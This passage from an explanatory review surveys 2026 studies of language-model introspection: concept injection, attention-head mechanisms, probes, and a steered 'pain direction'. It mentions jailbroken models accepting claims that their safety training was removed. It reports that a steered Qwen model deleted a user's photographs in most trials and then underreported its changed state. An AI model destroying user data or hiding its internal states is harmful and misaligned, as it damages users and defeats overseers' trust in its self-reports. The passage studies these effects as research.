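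The same study also supports part of Singh and colleagues' objection. In some conversations, the prompt falsely told the model that someone might have fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, the model's average accuracy on trials with and without an injection was 84%, compared with 70% when the prompt correctly described a change to its activations. The model was detecting a real change and accepting whatever explanation the question contained. A jailbroken model that agrees its safety training has been deleted could be doing the same. The effect of prompting is also hard to predict across models, as the explanatory document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

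Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the yes-or-no question with one about location. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". On injection trials, Gemma 3 12B named the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing. Without an injection, Llama named a position 37% of the time and the other two 11–12%. The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

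Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A small group of "gate heads" influences whether the model reports any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers pointed these heads at a different token, the models often reported that token's position instead. Macar and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, where early features that respond to an injection suppress later features that promote a default "no". Returning those later features to their normal levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

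Zou and colleagues answer the objection about anomalies by arguing that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define introspective access. On the factual part, they found that the model seldom reported a marked position when they put the concept word itself there without an injection. This does not overturn Singh and colleagues' result, because a single odd word is a much milder disturbance than a prompt telling a model that it is obsessed.

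A model may also need little introspective ability to locate an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and compared the model's answers with those of a probe. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the model reached 89.6%. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the weights were random, so a strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed by reporting this easily available signal, without broader access to its own computation.

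### A state that models did not report

A jailbreak changes a state that affects what the model does, so it is better compared to injecting a state that affects behaviour than to injecting an arbitrary word. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The name does not imply that models feel pain, and one critic argues that the direction only marks a topic.

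Ferrara added the direction to three open models' activations while they answered neutral questions, then asked the models what had changed. In a text-only condition, each model saw its altered answer again with nothing added to its activations. A test of privileged access must exclude everything the model could have inferred by reading its own words, and subtracting the text-only result does this.

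Across 108 combinations of model version, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials each, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models correctly named the injected emotion only twice when the text alone had not led them to do so. Qwen2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question and answer raised the rate to at most 1.9% at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used.

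The information was present in the models, since a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the report began. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller models reported the state correctly on all 40 new tasks, even though the visible text was identical in every condition. Removing a Qwen model's trained habit of denying feelings instead moved the model towards a single unemotional answer, with or without an injection. This suggests that, for this state at least, the habit of denial was not the only thing preventing an accurate report.

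These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Ferrara did not test Claude, which had done best on injected concepts. But the state was strong enough to change what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction and 16–29% under the sadness direction. When Ferrara asked the model about its state after such a choice, reactivating the pain direction made it less likely to report pain or any other change.
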